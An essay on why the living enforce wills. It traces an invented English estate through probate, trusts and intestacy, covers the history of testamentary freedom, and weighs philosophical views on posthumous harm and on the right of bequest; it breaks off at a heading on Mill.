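# Heirs, Testamentary Freedom and Why the Living Enforce the Wishes of the Dead

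## What happens to property when its owner dies

Inheritance is the passing of property from the dead to the living. In most legal systems, an owner can make a will, a document stating who is to have some or all of her property after her death. The person who makes a will is the testator. An heir, in the broad sense, is anyone who receives property on an owner's death, whether under a will or the general law. Testamentary freedom is the legal power to choose one's heirs by will. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a review by the Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, treats that freedom as a fundamental legal principle there.

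Inheritance is odd because courts uphold the claims of people who usually could not defend them by force, against others who could simply take the property. A dead owner cannot sue, vote, pay anyone or take revenge. A child of six can do little more, and an unborn grandchild can do nothing. Most adult heirs could not physically stop someone who held the house keys and bank passwords from keeping everything.

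Courts in England and Wales issue a document called a grant, which authorises someone to deal with a dead person's property. They issued 295,420 grants in 2025, according to *HMCTS update for probate firms* (2026), a bulletin from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. The official *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* puts the average wait for a grant at about five weeks. Most of this process is paperwork.

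### One estate, from will to trust

In an invented case, Margaret Ellis, a widow in Leeds, owns a house worth £240,000 and has £60,000 in savings. Her debts and funeral will come to £30,000. She has two grown sons, Tom and Colin, and has not spoken to Colin for years. Her will leaves £10,000 to a hospice, half of the rest to Tom, and the other half to Colin's six-year-old daughter, Rosie. Rosie's money is hers from the start, but a local solicitor, Mr Shah, will hold it until she turns 25. Margaret names her friend Joan as executor, the person who will carry out the will.

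Margaret's will takes effect only when she dies, and she can revoke it whenever she likes before then. While she lives, Tom has what lawyers call an expectancy. Sitkoff (2018), in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law*, explains that an expectancy becomes a legal right only when the owner dies. If Margaret gambles the savings away, or cuts Tom out next week, he has no claim that a court would hear. Sitkoff concludes that succession law protects the giver's interest, and that the heir's claim merely derives from it. Courts in nearly half the American states depart from this principle by letting a disappointed heir sue an outsider for interfering with an expected inheritance. Sitkoff thinks this development is probably harmful, and objects that such a suit assumes a right to inherit that nobody has while the owner is alive.

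Then Margaret dies, and Joan has to prove the will. She applies to the probate court, which checks that the document meets the formal rules that it be in writing, signed by Margaret and witnessed by two people. The rules matter because the one person who could say whether the will is genuine, whether she made it freely and what she meant by it is dead. Sitkoff, borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar John Langbein, calls this the "worst evidence" problem.

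The formalities for making a will keep out forgeries, but in England a will that fails to meet them is void even when the testator's wishes are clear. By 2018, eleven American states had adopted a rule that lets courts excuse such defects on clear and convincing evidence, and the Law Commission wants English judges to have a similar power. Rose (2026) reported in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* that ministers had still not formally responded to the Commission's 31 recommendations eighteen months after its report.

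Colin is the person most likely to object at this stage. He can lodge a caveat, which law firm Irwin Mitchell's briefing *High Court inheritance disputes stay at elevated levels, FOI data reveals* describes as a formal step to stop the court issuing a grant. He can then argue that his mother lacked the mental capacity to make a will, or that somebody deceived or coerced her. Lawyers call this coercion undue influence, meaning pressure that overpowered her mind without persuading her. In England, Colin would have to prove it. The Law Commission thinks that burden is too heavy, because coercion tends to happen in private and the main witness is dead.

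Colin can bring this challenge because he would receive a share if the will failed. A neighbour who merely finds the will unkind lacks standing, the right to bring a case. Because of this restriction, every will contest involves a living person who stands to gain financially.

If the will stands, Joan collects the estate, meaning everything Margaret owned. If a lodger has driven off in Margaret's car, Joan, who has a legal duty to the estate, can sue him for it. Executors have long had such powers. Durham University's *NEI law*, a list of historical probate statutes, includes an Act of 1330 that let executors sue for wrongs done to their testator. If Joan delays or takes the savings for herself, the heirs can take her to court.

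Creditors come before heirs. Joan must pay the £30,000 of debts first, and if she hands out the money too early she risks having to pay them herself. In 1215 Magna Carta put the king's claims on a dead debtor ahead of everyone else's. Ordinary creditors had to wait until 1691 for an Act against debtors who used their wills to put land out of reach. Lenders therefore want an orderly process so that they are repaid, whether or not they care about Margaret's wishes.

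Once Joan has paid the debts, she has £270,000 to distribute. The hospice gets its £10,000 and Tom gets £130,000, and either can sue Joan if she withholds their share. Tom may do what he likes with his money, including giving it to Colin.

Rosie's £130,000 goes to Mr Shah as trustee. A trust splits ownership between them. Mr Shah has legal title, so a bank or a buyer can deal with him as the owner. Rosie, as beneficiary, has what lawyers call equitable title, which lets her hold him to account. Under the American rules as Sitkoff describes them, which English law resembles in outline, a trustee owes a duty of loyalty (to act only in the beneficiary's interest) and a duty of prudence (to manage the property as a careful professional would). More detailed rules follow from these two, such as that the trustee must keep the trust's money apart from his own and keep proper records.

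The remedies do more than compensate for losses. Suppose Mr Shah secretly uses Rosie's £130,000 to buy a flat, sells it for £160,000 and puts the £130,000 back. Rosie is no worse off, but he still owes the trust the £30,000 profit. This is meant to deter trustees, who have much less reason to cheat if they cannot keep the gains.

Because Rosie is six, an adult has to sue on her behalf, perhaps a parent or a court-appointed guardian. Traditional American doctrine lets beneficiaries and fellow trustees sue, but not the person who created the trust, so Margaret could not have sued even if she had set up the trust in her lifetime. Reformers have begun to loosen that rule.

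Each complaint in this story comes from a living person or organisation with something to gain, or from someone acting for them. If Margaret had also asked Joan to keep the roses pruned, without making a gift depend on it, there would be no obvious plaintiff. This does not explain why courts listen to the plaintiffs who do come forward, since a court could just as well dismiss Tom's claim and let the strongest claimant keep the house.

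### When there is no will

Dying without a valid will is called intestacy. Sitkoff estimates that at least half of Americans die this way. The court then appoints an administrator, who does much the same work as an executor, and fixed rules determine who the heirs are. If Margaret had made no will, or if Colin had overturned her only will, the two brothers would take £135,000 each, and Rosie and the hospice would get nothing.

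A surviving husband or wife would come ahead of the sons. In England and Wales, the spouse takes the household belongings, the first £322,000 and half of the rest, and the children share the other half, according to *TSEM7826*, a page in the tax authority's manual on trusts and estates. If the estate were worth £500,000 besides the belongings, the spouse would get £411,000 and the children would share £89,000.

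According to Sitkoff, American legislators mainly try to distribute the property of someone who dies without a will as a typical person in that position would have wanted. He concedes that this involves a good deal of guesswork, and more of it as second marriages and unmarried couples become common. Legislators could instead have given the property to the state or to whoever reached it first. In England, the Crown takes the property only when there is no spouse and no relative of the kinds listed in the rules, even though it has more force at its disposal than any relative.

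### Three powers inside testamentary freedom

People who argue about testamentary freedom often run together three different powers.

The simplest of these powers is choosing who receives the property, which Margaret used when she passed over Colin. American law gives owners wide freedom in this choice. *Restraining Live Hand Control of Inheritance* (2020) quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, as saying that courts have no general authority to question whether a giver's choices were wise or fair. The power ends once the property is handed over, so when Tom has his £130,000, his mother's wishes no longer bind him.

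Attaching conditions to a gift goes further, because the owner then governs what a living person does. In *Shapira v. Union National Bank* (1974), an Ohio court upheld a father's will that left his son a share only if the son married a Jewish woman within seven years. A milder example is the American spendthrift trust, which prevents a beneficiary from selling his interest and his creditors from seizing it. In a 1909 passage that Sitkoff quotes, Pennsylvania's highest court said that the law looks "solely to the rights of the donor" in allowing such trusts, and denied that the reason was concern for heirs who are careless with money.

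English judges are less willing to enforce conditions like this. Rosie's money belongs to her outright, so at 18 she could demand all of it from Mr Shah, despite her grandmother's instruction to wait until 25. In most American states a court would refuse her if the delay was a material purpose of the trust. Both countries let Margaret leave the money to Rosie, but most American states give her more control over when Rosie receives it.

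An owner can also control property for generations through a trust that pays out to grandchildren, their children and so on. This is the fullest form of dead-hand control, and it can bind people the testator never met. The common law long limited it with the rule against perpetuities, which by Sitkoff's estimate ends this control after about a century, though most American states now allow trusts to last far longer.

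An argument for one of these powers need not support the others. The Law Commission defends testamentary freedom partly by arguing that people are best placed to judge the needs of their own family and friends. That is a decent reason to let Margaret choose between Tom and Colin. It is a weaker reason to let her set the terms on which Rosie may have the money nineteen years from now, and hardly a reason to let her direct the affairs of Rosie's great-grandchildren, because she knows nothing about their needs. Anyone explaining why the living obey the dead therefore has to specify which of these powers the explanation justifies.

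### How far the freedom has extended

Societies have also differed in how much freedom they give people to decide who inherits their property. Under the Twelve Tables, the earliest Roman code, a testator could leave his property as he pleased. Later Romans limited this freedom, though it remained broad. By the late Republic, children could challenge an "undutiful" will that gave them less than a quarter of what they would have received without one, on the fiction that their father must have been insane when he wrote it.

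In England after the Norman Conquest, owners could not leave most land by will. It went to the heir designated by law. Landowners got around this by transferring land during their lives to friends, who held it on instructions about what to do after the owner's death. This arrangement was an ancestor of the modern trust. Parliament ended the practice in the 1530s with the Statute of Uses, but this was so inconvenient that it passed the Statute of Wills in 1540, which allowed owners to leave land by will.

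The new statute gave only partial freedom. According to Chest of Books' *Of A Will Of Lands*, a chapter of an old treatise on property, an owner could leave all the land he held by socage (a tenure free of military service) but only two-thirds of what he held by knight service. The remaining third still descended to the legal heir, which preserved the Crown's feudal dues. Knight service ended in 1660, after which an owner could leave all such land as he chose.

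Different rules applied to money and goods. Local customs reserved part of a man's goods for his widow and children until Parliament abolished those customs in the province of York in 1692, in Wales in 1695 and in London in 1724, according to Durham University. The *Wills Act 1837* replaced the Tudor statute and still governs English wills.

The United States is now among the countries that give owners the most freedom to decide who inherits their property. Sitkoff considers American law unique among modern legal systems in how much control it gives people over their property after death. In almost every state, a parent can disinherit a child completely, although a surviving spouse can usually claim a share. English courts can override a will to provide for a child or other dependant. Testamentary freedom is narrow in much of continental Europe, where forced heirship reserves a fixed part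 of the estate for close family regardless of the will.

### The candidate explanations

There are five competing explanations for why the living enforce the wishes of the dead. One is that the dead still have interests, so a person who ignores a will harms or wrongs the testator. Another is that owning a thing includes the power to leave it to someone. A third is that enforcement benefits living owners, who want to know that others will honour their own wills. A fourth is that generations have a bargain, in which each protects the claims of the one before and expects the same from the one after. The fifth is that courts, trustees, creditors and relatives have their own reasons to see the property go where the will or the law sends it.

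## Whether the dead can be harmed or wronged

Suppose Joan had burned Margaret's will before anyone else saw it, so that Tom and Colin shared the whole estate. Most people would say that Joan had cheated Rosie and the hospice. Many would add that she had also done something to Margaret, and some philosophers think this alone gives courts a reason to enforce wills. Their argument runs as follows:

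1. People have interests in events after their own deaths.
2. Anyone who defeats such an interest harms or wrongs the person who held it.
3. A wrong of this kind can ground a legal right.
4. Courts should therefore enforce wills for the testator's own sake.

Few people deny that the living care about what happens after they die. Margaret wanted Rosie to have the money and would have been upset to learn that Colin would get it. It is harder to say that she still had a stake in this, called a posthumous interest, when Joan struck the match. Philosophers who debate this usually assume that a person stops existing at death. Without that assumption the puzzle might not arise, because if Margaret were watching from heaven, Joan could upset her as she could upset a living person.

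### Harm that nobody feels

Whether Joan harmed Margaret depends partly on what makes a life go well. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025), a survey of the debate, compares three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves, so nothing can harm Margaret once her experiences have ended. Desire theorists hold that it is bad for a person when something she wants doesn't happen, and people want many things to happen after they die. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them, and a few of these goods may depend on events after a person's death.

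Hedonism fits the common thought that the dead are past caring, but it is harder to accept when applied to the living. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. A hedonist has to say that nothing bad has happened to him. Anyone who disagrees believes that people can be harmed without feeling it, and so can't dismiss the harm to Margaret merely because she felt nothing.

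### The missing victim

Nagel's man, unlike the dead, still exists. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens after death.

Heathwood's principle is that something can be bad in itself for a person at a certain time only if she exists at that time. The cause can come before she exists, as when a company dumps toxic waste near a house and the waste sickens a child born there two years later.

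This leaves two possible dates for the harm to Margaret, and both look wrong. If the harm happened when Joan burned the will, nobody was there to suffer it. If it happened while Margaret was alive, Joan seems to have changed the past.

George Pitcher gave a well-known answer in 1984, which Hauskeller explains in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017). Pitcher takes the victim to be the "ante-mortem person", meaning the person as she was when alive. In his view, an event is a misfortune for someone when it goes against one of her more important desires or interests. He asks readers to imagine that the philosopher George Berkeley had a son with an inherited condition that made an early death certain, and that Berkeley died first, without knowing about it. Pitcher thinks Berkeley was unfortunate during his lifetime because his son was going to die young.

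On this account, Joan's fire makes something true about the past without causing anything in it. Pitcher, writing while Ronald Reagan was president, said that if the world blew up under the next president, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, the fire makes it true that Margaret spent her final years with a wish that was going to fail.

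Joel Feinberg, who did more than anyone to start the modern debate, adopted this view in the same year. In the 1970s he had said that a person's interests outlive her and are themselves harmed. He abandoned that position because it treated each interest as a person.

Hauskeller replies that Pitcher assumes a settled future. If Joan might still change her mind, it is not yet true that Margaret's wish will fail, so the fire would have to change the past after all. This does not seem to follow. Heathwood gives the example of a smoker who announces that she has just had her last cigarette, then lights another five years later. The new cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, without causing anything in the past. Heathwood adds that even someone who thinks the future is open can say that Margaret's wish became a frustrated wish on the day of the fire. That may sound strange,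 but it involves no backward causation.

Philosophers disagree more stubbornly about what harm is. Walter Glannon holds that an event harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she was. Margaret's body and mind on her last day were the same whether or not Joan later burned the will. If harm requires a change for the worse in the victim, Pitcher has shown only that one of Margaret's wishes failed.

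Hauskeller also points out that on Pitcher's view no life is ever finished. He imagines an author whose masterpiece is destroyed soon after his death. Two centuries later a copy turns up and the author becomes famous, but after a thousand years everyone has forgotten him again. Pitcher would apparently have to keep revising his verdict on how well the man's life went. A defender could accept this for a will that takes a year to carry out, but it is harder to accept for a perpetual trust, because the conduct of trustees in the year 3000 would still affect how well the founder's life went.

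### Wishes that nobody holds any more

Pitcher's view also requires the living to give weight to a wish that nobody now has, and people usually ignore such wishes. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. It would not be sensible for the father to plan for this, or for the son to feel bound by it at fifty.

Defenders of posthumous harm have tried to distinguish Margaret's case from the boy's. One suggestion is that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas Margaret's wish for Rosie had no such condition. But even if the boy had wanted the ride regardless of whether he later lost interest, he would still seem to lose nothing by staying on the ground. Another suggestion is that the cases differ because the boy changed his mind and Margaret never did. Heathwood answers that even if the boy had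 lost his wish through a blow to the head, most people would still ignore that wish.

English law on wills largely fits the change-of-mind answer. Margaret could revoke her will whenever she liked. If she had lost her mental capacity after signing it, the will would still have stood, even if she no longer remembered Rosie's name. Judges thus give weight to a settled wish that someone has lost but never revised. They may do this for good practical reasons, so it is weak evidence that ignoring such a wish harms anyone.

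Dating the harm to Margaret's lifetime raises a further worry, because people care less about harms that are over. Derek Parfit imagined a hospital patient who doesn't know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. The patient would hope he had already had the ten hours. If Joan's fire adds a harm to Margaret's past, perhaps the living can dismiss it in the same way. Heathwood thinks the defender could then be right that Margaret was harmed but have no reason to care about it. He notes, though, that this bias towards the future makes more sense for pain than for failed wishes, and that bystanders may have no reason to share it.

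### Harm that does not depend on wishes

Barbara Baum Levenbook avoids most of these problems about desire. In *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013), she argues that events after a person's death can lower that person's welfare. On her account, degradation is bad for a person in itself, whatever that person wants or feels. She starts with the case of a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma, and argues that abusing a corpse similarly degrades the person whose body it was.

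The example is powerful, and it does not depend on the victim's experience. However, Levenbook declines to say when the harm occurs, which Heathwood regards as a real gap. Pitcher can date the harm to the years when Margaret held the wish, but Levenbook's appeal to degradation provides no such date. Her account also fits corpses better than wills. Sending £130,000 to Colin instead of Rosie disobeys Margaret, but it is not obviously degrading. Joan might degrade her by reading the will aloud at a party to amuse the guests and then burning it.

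### Wrongs without harm

Ernest Partridge, an early critic of Feinberg, argued in 1981 that nothing anyone does now can alter a completed life, so the dead have no interests left to damage. He accepted that, by the same reasoning, a betrayal does not harm a living person who never feels it in any way. Yet he thought it wrong to slander the dead or ignore their wills. People make promises and agreements that are meant to hold after their deaths, and Partridge argued that the survivors have reason to keep up this practice because they depend on it too.

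Hauskeller separates harm from wrong more sharply. He suggests that wronging someone is like remembering her, which one can do long after she has died, whereas harming her is like kicking her, which requires her to be there. If Joan promised Margaret to carry out the will and then burned it, she wronged Margaret by breaking her word, whether or not this made Margaret's life go worse.

This defense of the claim that the dead can be victims assumes less, because it takes no stand on well-being. It may not fully avoid Epicurus's objection, since someone who thinks that only an existing person can be harmed may also think that only an existing person's rights can be violated. It also applies to fewer cases than a theory of wills must cover, because Joan may have made a promise, but neither Colin nor the judge promised Colin's mother anything.

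### Boonin's defence

David Boonin makes the fullest recent case for posthumous wrongs in *Dead Wrong* (2019). He begins with Clyfford Still, an American painter who spent most of his career trying to ensure that either a single museum would hold his work or nobody would see it. About thirty years after Still's death, such a museum took in roughly 2,400 pieces. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that a dealer who had scattered the paintings around the world would have harmed him.

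*David Boonin* (Timmerman 2022), a review of Boonin's book, lays out his argument that people can be harmed after they die. In one example, Carol has agreed to be faithful to Bob but secretly cheats on him, and he never finds out. Boonin holds that Carol harms Bob, and that the best explanation is that she has frustrated something he wanted. People also want things to happen after their deaths, and others can frustrate those wants too, so an act can harm a person after she has died. He thinks it is a short step from there to a moral reason against the act.

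Boonin counts only desires that are relevant to the person's own life. He adds this restriction to deal with a case of Parfit's, in which someone meets a sick stranger, hopes the stranger will recover and never hears of him again. The recovery seems to do nothing for the person who hoped for it. Margaret's wish about who gets her house probably meets this restriction. Her hopes for Rosie's great-grandchildren are more like hopes for a stranger, so Boonin's argument supports her choice of heir better than it would support a trust lasting two hundred years.

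Boonin has a clever answer to the worry about backward causation. He argues that Carol harms Bob the moment she cheats, even if he is a thousand miles away. No physical cause acts instantly over a distance, so frustrating a wish cannot be a form of physical causation. If distance does not prevent the harm, time need not prevent it either. Timmerman accepts the comparison but thinks it might count against the theory that frustrated desires harm people at all. He expects the book to persuade mainly readers who already shared Boonin's judgement about Carol.

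Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, is more hopeful. A reader who thinks Carol merely broke a promise, or that honest relationships are good in themselves, could reach a similar conclusion about the dead from either idea. The argument could therefore appeal to more readers, though still not to a committed hedonist.

Chan's main complaint is that Boonin says too little about how to weigh the dead against the living. In the late 1700s the cemeteries of Paris were overflowing, and the city moved the bones to the Catacombs, where tourists now look at them. The dead would presumably have objected, but the living clearly benefited. Boonin suggests comparing the strength of the desires on each side. This matters a great deal for wills, because almost every will leaves somebody worse off. Margaret's will costs Colin £135,000, and he may well want the money more than she wanted him not to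 have it.

### From a wrong to a legal right

People often wrong one another in ways that never reach a court, such as lying to a friend about why they missed her party. So even if Joan wronged Margaret, that alone doesn't explain why Margaret should have a legal right.

In *Rights of the Dead* (2009), Smolensky first asks who can hold rights. Some legal theorists say that a right-holder must be able to make choices, which excludes the dead and people in comas. Others say that a right protects somebody's interests. Smolensky prefers this interest theory because American courts speak of the rights of people who cannot choose, such as Terri Schiavo, a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose case reached the federal courts in 2005. Her case shows that people can have rights without being able to choose, but it does less to answer Epicurus, because she was alive.

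The rights that Smolensky describes have four limits. Somebody must be able to exercise them on the dead person's behalf, so the right to marry ends at death. They must protect something important. They fade with time. For example, most American state laws that let estates control the commercial use of a dead celebrity's identity limit that control to between ten and a hundred years. Finally, the rights may give way when they conflict with the interests of the living.

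She argues that judges care about the dead themselves, partly because they talk about the rights of the dead, which they would have no need to do if they wanted only to influence living people. But judges say many things for convenience, so their language may not show what they believe. Roman courts, for example, set aside undutiful wills by pretending that the father had been insane.

*Hecht v. Superior Court*, a dispute over a dead man's frozen sperm, is better evidence. The man had left it to his partner, Deborah Hecht, so that she could have his child. In 1996 a California appeals court held that she could use it but could not sell it or give it away, because that would defeat his intentions. The court restricted the one living person he had meant to benefit, so her gain cannot explain the restriction. The decision is a weak precedent, though, because the state's supreme court ordered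 the opinion not to be officially published.

The law of slander suggests that courts do not enforce wills to protect the interests of the dead. Philosophers on both sides treat lies about the dead as one of the clearest cases of a posthumous wrong, yet an executor cannot sue over such lies, as Smolensky herself notes. If courts aimed to protect posthumous interests, reputation would be an obvious interest to protect. But they will enforce Margaret's will, under which Tom and Rosie stand to receive £130,000 each, without protecting her reputation.

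Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, denies that the dead have any rights over property. He argues that ownership ends when the owner dies, and he attacks the examples that make posthumous harm seem plausible. He asks readers to imagine a lie about a dead woman that upsets no friend or relative, reveals no malice in the liar and would be permissible in other respects. He thinks such a lie would not be wrong. It is hard to carry out this thought experiment without suspecting that the lie must hurt someone.

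Lam accepts that something is bad about a life's work coming to nothing. Philosophers call the wish to avoid this a "not-for-naught" desire, and it may be what moves people to found schools and leave instructions for running them. But Lam says the badness belongs to the world in general and does not injure the founder. Many people leave no mark after they die, and he doubts that anyone harms them by failing to take up their projects.

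Lam then grants, for the sake of argument, that the dead can be harmed. He describes a man who spends his life on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia, the disease that killed his mother, and whose dying wish is that others publish his book. They publish it out of respect, though they think it dangerous, and hundreds of readers die after avoiding proper treatment. Lam argues that if thwarting a dead man's project can wrong him, so can carrying it out when it has become harmful. Only the living can know which they are doing, so he concludes that they should do what is best for the living, and that it is just a happy coincidence if the dead wanted the same thing.

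The last step goes too far. The pneumonia book shows that preventing serious harm can override a dead person's wish, as it can a living person's. It does not show that the wish doesn't matter when the stakes are ordinary. Nobody dies whether Rosie or Colin gets the money, so even a small obligation to Margaret could settle the matter. The story does rule out a right that defeats every competing claim, but hardly anyone defends such a right.

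In *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead* (*Legal Theory*, 2022), Dale Dorsey argues that the wishes of the dead matter because of the living's relations of friendship with them, whatever one thinks about the welfare of the dead. Friends have reason to help with one another's aims even when nobody's welfare is at stake. If a friend wants to take a present to her mother, that is a reason to give her a lift, even if she would be no better off for it. This account avoids the problem of identifying when a dead person is harmed, since the reason belongs to a living friend.

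Dorsey needs a further argument to explain why courts should respect Margaret's wishes, since a probate judge was not her friend. He appeals to civic friendship, a tie between people who share political institutions, and in particular to each citizen's relation to those institutions. That tie is weak. It might give the state some reason to respect Margaret's wishes, but it is hard to see how it could do much to settle whether she may disinherit a son.

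### Kafka's manuscripts and an unheard promise

When Franz Kafka died in 1924, he left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, diaries and letters. Brod published *The Trial* in 1925 and *The Castle* in 1926. He later said he had told Kafka in person that he would refuse.

Pitcher and Boonin would have to say that Brod probably harmed Kafka, though they could add that the gain to readers justified it. They could also ask what Kafka really wanted, since he chose the one executor who had told him no. For Hauskeller, much depends on whether Brod had given his word, and by Brod's own account he had refused. Partridge would consider the damage to the practice of trusting executors, which is rather small when the executor has refused in advance. On Levenbook's theory, the answer depends on which papers were published, because publishing a great novel hardly degrades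 its author but publishing his private diaries might.

Lam's principle most easily justifies Brod's decision to keep the novels, since the living are better off with them. But it makes the decision a little too easy, because it implies that Brod had no reason even to hesitate on Kafka's account, and most people think he faced a real dilemma. Friendship explains the dilemma better. On Dorsey's view, Brod had a reason to burn the papers because Kafka was his friend and had asked him to, although a friend might also feel bound to preserve the best of Kafka's work.

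American courts might well have sided with Brod. Smolensky reports that they limit a testator's power to order the destruction of valuable art, manuscripts and buildings. In 1975 a Missouri court refused to carry out a woman's instruction to demolish her house, because she had given no reason and her neighbours would have suffered. She would have had more freedom to demolish it while she was alive. Judges are wary of destruction by will because the testator no longer bears the loss.

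A deathbed promise tests the theories differently. A dying man hands his nurse a locket, and she promises to give it to his grandson. Nobody else is in the room and the grandson has never heard of the locket, so the nurse could keep it without anyone ever knowing.

The secrecy removes most of the usual reasons for keeping promises to the dead. No other patient will lose confidence in nurses' promises, so Partridge cannot cite any visible damage to the practice and has to say that a secret breach is wrong by the practice's own rules. Lam can cite the grandson's loss of the locket and what the theft would reveal about the nurse, but would have little left to say if the grandson had died the week before. Dorsey's account depends on whether a nurse and her patient count as friends. Boonin and Pitcher, who appeal to posthumous interests, can explain the wrong more easily than the others, because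 the old man wanted his grandson to have the locket and the nurse's secrecy does not change that.

The law, however, can do nothing for him. Smolensky says that, for legal purposes, an interest survives death only if there is a record of it, on paper or in someone's memory. Here the only record is the memory of the one person with a motive to suppress it. Even with a witness, a spoken gift meant to take effect at death would generally fail as a will in England, because it was not written and signed.

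### Agreement on wills without agreement on death

If the argument for posthumous interests succeeds, it gives the living a reason to honour the wishes of the dead, though the weight of that reason is uncertain and probably declines over time. The argument can hardly explain why so many societies enforce wills, because those societies have never agreed about what death is. Chan recalls her Buddhist grandmother lighting incense every morning before photographs of dead relatives. She also describes African traditions in which the "living dead" remain members of the community for as long as people remember them, and cease to exist once forgotten. An English probate judge may think all of this false and still enforce the will that leaves Margaret's money to Rosie.

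The societies that honour the dead most do not give them the most control over property. Lam quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who found only two historical cases of complete or nearly complete testamentary freedom, the Roman Republic and English law, and added the United States in his own day. Many other peoples have revered their ancestors while letting custom decide who inherits. This is loose evidence, but we would expect the opposite pattern if people enforced wills because they believed the dead have interests.

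Epicurus left a will, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius copied out. It gave his property to two heirs on condition that they let his school go on using his garden, and it set aside income for celebrating his birthday every year. Cicero thought this absurd in a man who taught that death was nothing to us. But Epicurus could care about his friends and his school while he was alive without contradicting this teaching, and he needed other people to carry out his instructions whether or not they thought that failing to do so would harm him.

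## Whether owning a thing includes the right to leave it to others

Margaret could have given Rosie £130,000 on any day of her life, and nobody would have asked her to justify it. Many people infer that she was entitled to do the same thing by will. Their argument needs no theory about whether the dead can be harmed, because the right it defends belongs to a living owner:

1. An owner may give her property to anyone at any time in her life.
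2. A bequest, meaning a gift made by will, is a gift that takes effect at death.
3. An owner may therefore leave her property to anyone by will.

Hardly anyone who accepts private property would stop people giving presents. The doubtful step is the claim that a bequest is a gift.

### Whether a bequest is really a gift

If Margaret gives Tom her car, she no longer owns it. If she leaves it to him in her will, she gives nothing away while she is alive, because she can still revoke the will. Once she is dead, she owns nothing and cannot give anything away.

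In *Blackstone on Property*, a chapter from his *Commentaries* of the 1760s, the English judge William Blackstone argued that by nature a man's control over his goods ends when he dies. If it lasted one moment longer, he could direct the goods for a million ages, which Blackstone found absurd. He thought that without civil law, a dead man's house would belong to whoever moved in next. In his view, governments created inheritance and wills to prevent the endless fights that would follow, so both are "creatures of the civil or municipal laws".

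Blackstone held that a son has no natural right to inherit and that an owner has no natural right to leave property by will. He therefore thought people were mistaken to feel that a father who disinherited his son had violated natural justice. He also rejected the view that an heir should in conscience hand over land left to someone else by a will with two witnesses, when the law required three.

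His remark about a million ages proves less than he thought. Someone could hold that Margaret may choose the next owner of her house but that her control ends there. The remark is a better argument against perpetual trusts than against simple bequests. But his main point, that a dead woman cannot transfer anything, still stands.

Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian lawyer, considers this a trivial drafting problem. Lawyers could read every will as transferring the property an instant before death, while the owner still exists. This is less artificial than it sounds, because people often arrange transfers in advance. If Margaret tells her bank to pay Tom £100 on 1 June unless she cancels, the payment is her gift even if she is asleep when it goes through.

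Moving the transfer back by an instant fixes the timing, but Margaret still kept everything for as long as she could use it. Suppose she had signed a binding contract on Monday to sell the house on Friday, and died on Wednesday. Most people would say the buyer should get the house, because he acquired a right to it on Monday, when Margaret gave up her freedom to sell to someone else. Tom acquired no such right when his mother signed her will. The sale therefore shows that owners can bind themselves and their successors, but not that ownership lets them stay unbound until death and bind everyone else afterwards.

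The philosopher Hillel Steiner raises this difficulty in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He sides with the theorists who say that a right-holder must be able to make choices, so he asks who holds the right that matches Joan's duty to distribute the estate. Margaret can no longer enforce or waive anything. Rosie can sue, but only because the law already treats the will as having given her the money, which is the point in dispute. Lawyers have traditionally dealt with this by treating the executor as if she carried on the dead person's legal identity. Steiner concludes that bequest is a legal fiction. In his view, the property of the dead belongs to nobody, and everyone has an equal claim to a share of its value.

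A defender of bequest can prefer the interest theory of rights to Steiner's theory, because Steiner's also implies that six-year-old Rosie has no rights. But the defender then has to show that Margaret's interests survived her, a question the argument from ownership was supposed to avoid.

Even if Margaret had no right to choose her heir, it doesn't follow that the state or the public has a right to her house. On Blackstone's view, the house would by nature go to the next occupant, who might well be Tom, since he has the keys. Sidgwick, in *The Elements of Politics*, thought the law would have to intervene at an owner's death even if she had left no will. A rule is still needed to determine who gets the property, and the objections to a natural right of bequest don't provide one.

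### Locke and the claims of children

In *Two Treatises of Government*, written in the late seventeenth century, John Locke asked why, if the right to property is personal to the parents, their goods do not return to the common stock of mankind when the parents die. He rejected the answer that everyone had agreed to let the children have them, because no one had ever asked for everyone's consent. Instead, he based the children's claim on their parents' duties. He argued that God gave people a right to use the earth in order to survive, and also a strong desire to live on through their descendants. Children are born helpless, so parents have to support them as comfortably as the parents' means allow. Parents therefore never own their goods purely for themselves, and when they die the children take full possession of what was already partly theirs.

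Locke was arguing against Robert Filmer, who traced kings' authority to an inheritance from Adam. Locke replied that a child inherits goods because they are for the child's own benefit, but that political power is for the benefit of the governed, so a son cannot inherit it in the same way. He also denied that the eldest son had any natural claim to the whole estate, since the younger children needed support just as much.

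This gives Rosie's generation a better argument than it gives Margaret. A right based on children's needs belongs to the heirs, and taken alone it would stop a parent from disinheriting a dependent child. Yet Locke also wrote that property descends to the children only if the owner has not granted it to someone else. Kendrick (2011), in *The Lockean Rights of Bequest and Inheritance*, reconciles these claims by treating inheritance as an imputed bequest. If someone dies without a will, she is presumed under natural law to have meant her closest family to have her goods. If she left a will, it stands, but her dependants' needs come first. Both bequest and inheritance are also subject to a duty of charity towards people in need.

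On Kendrick's reading, Margaret may leave Colin nothing, because he is a grown man who can support himself. She could not have done so when he was six. This position is sensible, but it assumes that owners can decide who gets their goods when they die, and Locke's account of children's needs does not explain why they can.

Locke argued for a natural right partly on the grounds that the practice was universal. Blackstone replied that people often mistake a long-standing custom for nature. He suggested that the practice began because a man's children were usually at his bedside when he died, and so were the first to take possession. Edward Christian, who later edited Blackstone's work, disagreed. He thought parental affection so universal that even in the most savage state nobody would accept that a stranger had as good a claim as the children. That may be true, but it supports only the family's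 claim and doesn't help a testator who prefers the stranger.

### Mill's case for wills without inheritance

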